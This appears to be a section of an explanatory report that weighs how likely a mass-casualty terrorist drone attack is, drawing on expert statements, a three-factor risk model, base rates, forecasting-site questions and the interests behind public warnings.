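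Judging by the UNOCT survey, leaks from arsenals are a small part of the problem today. Few armies have large stocks of autonomous drones yet, so there has been little to steal. After Libya's government fell in 2011, weapons from its depots spread to conflicts across the region. If armies buy autonomous drones in large numbers, these could spread the same way when another government collapses. Secure storage and good records would reduce that danger even without a treaty.

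A ban could also make the people it is meant to protect less safe. Some defences against drones have to react within seconds, and a treaty that restricted all autonomous weapons might restrict them too. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. A ban limited to those weapons would still allow defences to shoot down unoccupied drones automatically.

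## How likely is a mass-casualty drone attack?

A mass-casualty drone attack on any particular gathering is very unlikely, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that one will happen somewhere in the coming years. Experts who seem to disagree are often talking about different periods and kinds of attack. They do disagree about how many people will attempt a mass-casualty attack and whether those people can get explosives.

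### Low odds at one event, higher odds over decades

In April 2026, the Center for Internet Security said the probability of a mass-casualty attack with armed drones at a large public gathering was "low". Less than three weeks later, Chuck Wexler, the executive director of PERF, told members that he thought an attack in the United States was "only a matter of time".

Both judgements can be right, because the first is about a single gathering and the second sets no time limit. Suppose a country holds 2,000 large gatherings a year, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a mass-casualty drone attack. An organiser could fairly call that risk low, but the country's chance of at least one attack would be about 2 per cent in one year, 18 per cent in ten years and 63 per cent in fifty.

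Wexler also set a lower bar. He wrote of "an attack", so a drone that injured one person would prove him right.

Calling an attack "a matter of time" is not much use to a planner, because the same is true of almost any risk over a long enough period. If the yearly chance is 5 per cent, an attack becomes more likely than not after 14 years, but at 0.1 per cent that takes nearly 700 years. A city would prepare very differently in the two cases, and neither Wexler nor the Center for Internet Security gave a probability.

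### Attempts, success and severity

Kempkey and colleagues multiply their three factors to get the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism:

Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

They examine how wars that are not between great powers, combined with better AI, might change each factor. They rate how likely each of three routes is to increase a factor, both now and as AI advances.

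| Route | Attempt rate rises | Success rate rises | Severity rises | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Skills and weapons spread from war zones** | Unlikely, now and later | Likely now, highly likely later | Unlikely now, realistic possibility later | Moderate |
| **AI helps people plan attacks** | Realistic possibility now, likely later | Realistic possibility now, likely later | Unlikely now, realistic possibility later | Moderate |
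| **AI helps groups work together** | Unlikely now, realistic possibility later | Unlikely now, realistic possibility later | Unlikely now, realistic possibility later | Low |

On their scale, "unlikely" means a 25 to 35 per cent chance, a "realistic possibility" 40 to 50 per cent, "likely" 55 to 75 per cent and "highly likely" 80 to 90 per cent.

They give their highest rating to the effect of war zones on the success rate, because people gain practical experience there. They are least confident about AI helping groups to cooperate, because they know of no alliance that would have been impossible without it.

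Kempkey and colleagues estimate the direction of change in each of the three factors, but not its size. Their ratings are therefore compatible with all three rising by 1 per cent, which would raise expected harm by about 3 per cent, or with all three doubling, which would raise it eightfold. The ratings also depend on armed groups obtaining sufficiently capable AI, and the researchers do not forecast when that will happen.

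The model's odds cover catastrophic terrorism of every kind, including biological weapons, not just drone attacks. However, Kempkey and colleagues treat Ukraine's swarm software as the most concrete way attacks could become more severe.

The rating that skills from war zones are unlikely to increase attempts is open to question. It is based on the argument that skill does not give anyone a motive, but someone who already has a motive may be more willing to try a method that looks likely to work. A higher success rate could therefore lead to more attempts.

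### Why sceptics expect other weapons

One reason to doubt that a mass-casualty drone attack is likely is that military explosives are hard to get outside war zones. In 2018, Stewart judged that terrorists' drones were a limited threat in such places because the small drones then in use mostly dropped military grenades. In *Drone Threat 2025*, Stewart (2025) found that this judgement had held up. Drones had become far cheaper and more plentiful since 2018, but military explosives had not. Ukraine fills its drone munitions with military explosives, while Mexican cartels make their own explosives and get much weaker results.

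Stewart writes that would-be bombers in the West have struggled to buy or make explosives, and that plots have shifted towards guns, vehicles and knives. European police figures for 2024, cited by Kempkey and colleagues, are consistent with a preference for simple methods: 22 arson attacks, 11 bombings, eight stabbings and six shootings.

Many attackers evidently prefer a weapon they can get right away to one that might kill more people but would take months of work, and knives are the clearest example. *Trends and characteristics of terrorist attacks using edged weapons over five decades* describes a surge of knife attacks between 2014 and 2020, in which the known lone attackers were concentrated in Western Europe and North America. Most of the attacks caused only one or two casualties.

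Terrorist drone attacks have not been especially deadly either. A review of the Global Terrorism Database counted 76 such attacks between 2016 and 2019, or about 19 a year, according to *Unmanned aerial vehicles and pre-hospital emergency medicine*. They were becoming more frequent but killed fewer people than ordinary explosive attacks.

Attempts are rare in the West. Stijn Willem van 't Land found 34 attacks and attempted attacks from 2010 to 2025, or about two a year. Dass notes that most plots by lone actors to use drones have failed. The organisations with the most money and experience have also weakened. Analysts cited in *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (Ruberry, 2026) describe the global jihadist movement as fractured and unable to carry out anything as sophisticated as the attacks of 11 September 2001, although they think new technology makes today's threats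 just as dangerous.

Warnings about drone attacks go back years. In February 2018, ASDNews' *Next Terrorist Attack With Commercially Available Drones?* promoted a market study that called a terrorist drone attack a "matter of time", and reported a rising threat to Europe and North America. PERF held its first meeting on malicious drones in 2019 and called the resulting publication a wake-up call. Since then, no small drone has caused mass casualties in a Western country at peace. According to SmarterArticles, PERF acknowledged in its September 2026 report that the United States has not had even the small drone attacks that have injured people elsewhere.

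### Why the quiet years may mislead

Eight years without an attack are good evidence that the risk is not high, but they do little to rule out a moderate one. If the chance of an attack were 30 per cent a year, there would be only a 6 per cent chance of eight years without one. At 5 per cent a year, that chance would be about two in three, and at 1 per cent, more than nine in ten. These figures assume that the yearly chance stays the same, which people who expect an attack dispute.

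Terrorists have sometimes taken decades to adopt a method. Paterson and Khalil point out that Peruvian revolutionaries first hijacked an aircraft in 1931, and that Japan organised suicide attacks by its pilots in the Second World War. Hijackings did not become common until the late 1960s, and militant groups took up suicide bombing on a large scale only in the 1980s. A long period with few attacks therefore doesn't show that terrorists won't adopt a method later.

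Such examples are easy to pick with hindsight, however, and people rarely list the methods that experts feared but terrorists ignored. Nerve gas, for example, has remained very rare in terrorism since the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, despite thirty years of concern.

The obstacles to such an attack have shrunk. Drones cost less, software does more of the flying, and Paterson and Khalil add that 3D printers and freely shared designs make it easier to modify an aircraft. Chatham House concludes that malicious drone use in Europe is becoming "more achievable, prevalent, and dangerous". The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* predicts that extremists will draw new tactics from the war in Ukraine. But Paterson and Khalil accept that domestic extremists will not be able to match what armies do with drones.

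Wars have also trained many drone pilots. Earlier foreign fighters give some idea of how many might be dangerous. Thomas Hegghammer, cited by Kempkey and colleagues, found that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad came back to join a plot at home, but that plots with such veterans were more likely to kill. Those fighters had already joined a violent movement, whereas most drone pilots in Ukraine are soldiers in a national army, so the share who turn to terrorism should be far smaller. Still, a plot may need only one pilot, and even a tiny share of such a large group could be several people.

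A government could provide the explosives as well as the pilots. Health-ISAC, a network through which hospitals and health companies share security warnings, suggests in *The Growing Threat of Drones Being Used by Extremists and Criminals* (2026) that groups linked to Iran or Russia could therefore be more capable than Islamic State cells. Governments do give such help in war. According to Kempkey and colleagues, Ukraine reportedly sent about 150 FPV drones and 20 operators to the Syrian rebels of HTS, though HTS had been making its own drones since 2019 and the help seems to have mattered little. A government has more to lose than a terrorist cell if investigators trace a massacre to it, which may be why suspected state operations in Europe have so far mostly caused disruption.

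Cheaper aircraft and better pilots make an attack easier to attempt, but explosives are still hard to get, and a drone with a weak bomb or no bomb will rarely kill many people. The first successful attack on civilians in a Western country is therefore more likely to injure a few people than to kill dozens. Health-ISAC also expects a gradual change from reconnaissance to limited attacks, rather than a sudden rise in large and sophisticated ones. A minor attack could still kill many people if a fleeing crowd were crushed against a locked gate.

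### What have forecasters put numbers on?

On public forecasting sites, people give probabilities for precisely worded questions, and the sites later record what happened. These sites have related questions, but none about a mass-casualty drone attack on a crowd.

- **Any death from a drone:** in Metaculus' *Will someone in the U.S. be killed by a drone before 2018*, 194 forecasters gave a 15 per cent chance that this would happen by the end of 2018. It did not. The question was about a single death, and its title did not require an attacker.
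- **More than 25 deaths from terrorism:** Metaculus' *Will there be another terrorist attack causing more than 25 deaths* (2018) covered the United States until the start of 2020 and allowed any weapon. Its 61 forecasters gave a 25 per cent chance, and again it did not happen.
- **A coordinated attack with at least five deaths:** Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a complex coordinated terrorist attack (CCTA) in the US* (2026) runs until the end of 2026 and also allows any weapon, but there must be several attackers. Good Judgment Open has a matching question for continental Europe.
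- **Any crime with an FPV drone:** traders in Manifold's *Will an FPV drone be used in the commission of a crime* (2025), a market that uses play money, put the chance at 84 per cent for 2025. The crime could happen in any country except Russia, but illegal flying and acts of war did not count.

Kempkey and colleagues also cite a 2021 UN survey of 27 experts, all of whom thought terrorists were likely to misuse AI. Of these, 44 per cent called misuse "very likely" and the rest "somewhat likely". Misuse could mean anything from making propaganda to guiding a weapon.

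These forecasts depend heavily on how the questions are worded. One person killing fifty people with ten drones would not count under the Good Judgment Open questions, because there was only one attacker, although three gunmen killing five people without a drone would count. Manifold's 84 per cent does not measure the risk of a drone attack, because a single burglary could have settled the question.

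The second Metaculus question does give a rough ceiling on the chance of a drone attack that kills more than 25 people, because such an attack is only one of many ways for a terrorist to kill that many. Anyone who accepted the 25 per cent estimate therefore had to put the chance of such a drone attack in the United States in 2019 lower, and probably much lower, because terrorists who killed that many had nearly always used guns, bombs or vehicles. The ceiling applies only to deaths, and an attack that injured dozens would be more likely.

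If the forecasts of 15 and 25 per cent were exactly right and the two events were unrelated, there was about a 64 per cent chance that neither would happen. The fact that neither did doesn't show that the forecasters were too worried.

A more useful question would specify a country and a deadline, require that small drones caused most of the harm, include people injured as well as killed, and exclude attacks by armies. Forecasters would still have very few past cases to go on, but their answers could be compared with one another and checked later.

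### Who gains from a warning?

Many of the people who warn about drones would benefit if governments spent more on stopping them. Police1 quotes a vice president for drones and counter-drone systems at Motorola Solutions, which supports PERF's series of reports, on the need to watch the sky. Participants at PERF's meeting in May advised police forces to apply for grants for counter-drone training and technology. According to Unmanned Airspace, a federal programme offers state and local agencies $500 million, and they can spend part of a separate $625 million in World Cup grants on detection equipment. The National Fraternal Order of Police, a police union, lobbied Congress for wider powers in December 2025, Police1 reports.

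Companies that sell counter-drone equipment also publish warnings. Police Magazine's *New DroneShield Report Reveals Serious Gaps in Airport, Critical Infrastructure Counter-Drone Security* (2026) reproduces a press release about a DroneShield survey in which 60 per cent of organisations said they had no legal authority to act against unauthorised drones. Dedrone (2025) launched its report on growing drone threats at a London arms fair where it was also exhibiting its products.

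The warnings could still be right despite these interests. Police officers would have to deal with an attack, and they know about cases that the public does not. But even an official with no budget to defend has a reason to exaggerate. Few people remember a warning if nothing happens, but an official who stayed silent before a massacre might lose their job. Wexler blames the attacks of 11 September 2001 on a "failure of imagination". Imagining an attack can help people see that it is possible, but they can also vividly imagine many things that hardly ever happen.

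In the three-factor model, DroneShield's survey is evidence about the success rate, because an attack is more likely to work where nobody is allowed to stop it. The thousands of illegal flights that PERF cites show how hard it would be to notice an attacker. Neither shows how many people are trying to kill anyone, which is the number the sceptics and their critics disagree about most.

A judgement that goes against its author's interest deserves extra weight. Stewart works for TorchStone, a security consultancy that could expect more business if clients were frightened, yet he argued that drones were less dangerous to people at home than on the battlefield. The Center for Internet Security sells memberships to state and local governments, but it still described the probability of a massacre as low. The Australian Federal Police funded the project behind Paterson and Khalil's brief, so their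 admission about the limits of domestic extremists is more persuasive than their call for new counter-drone task forces.
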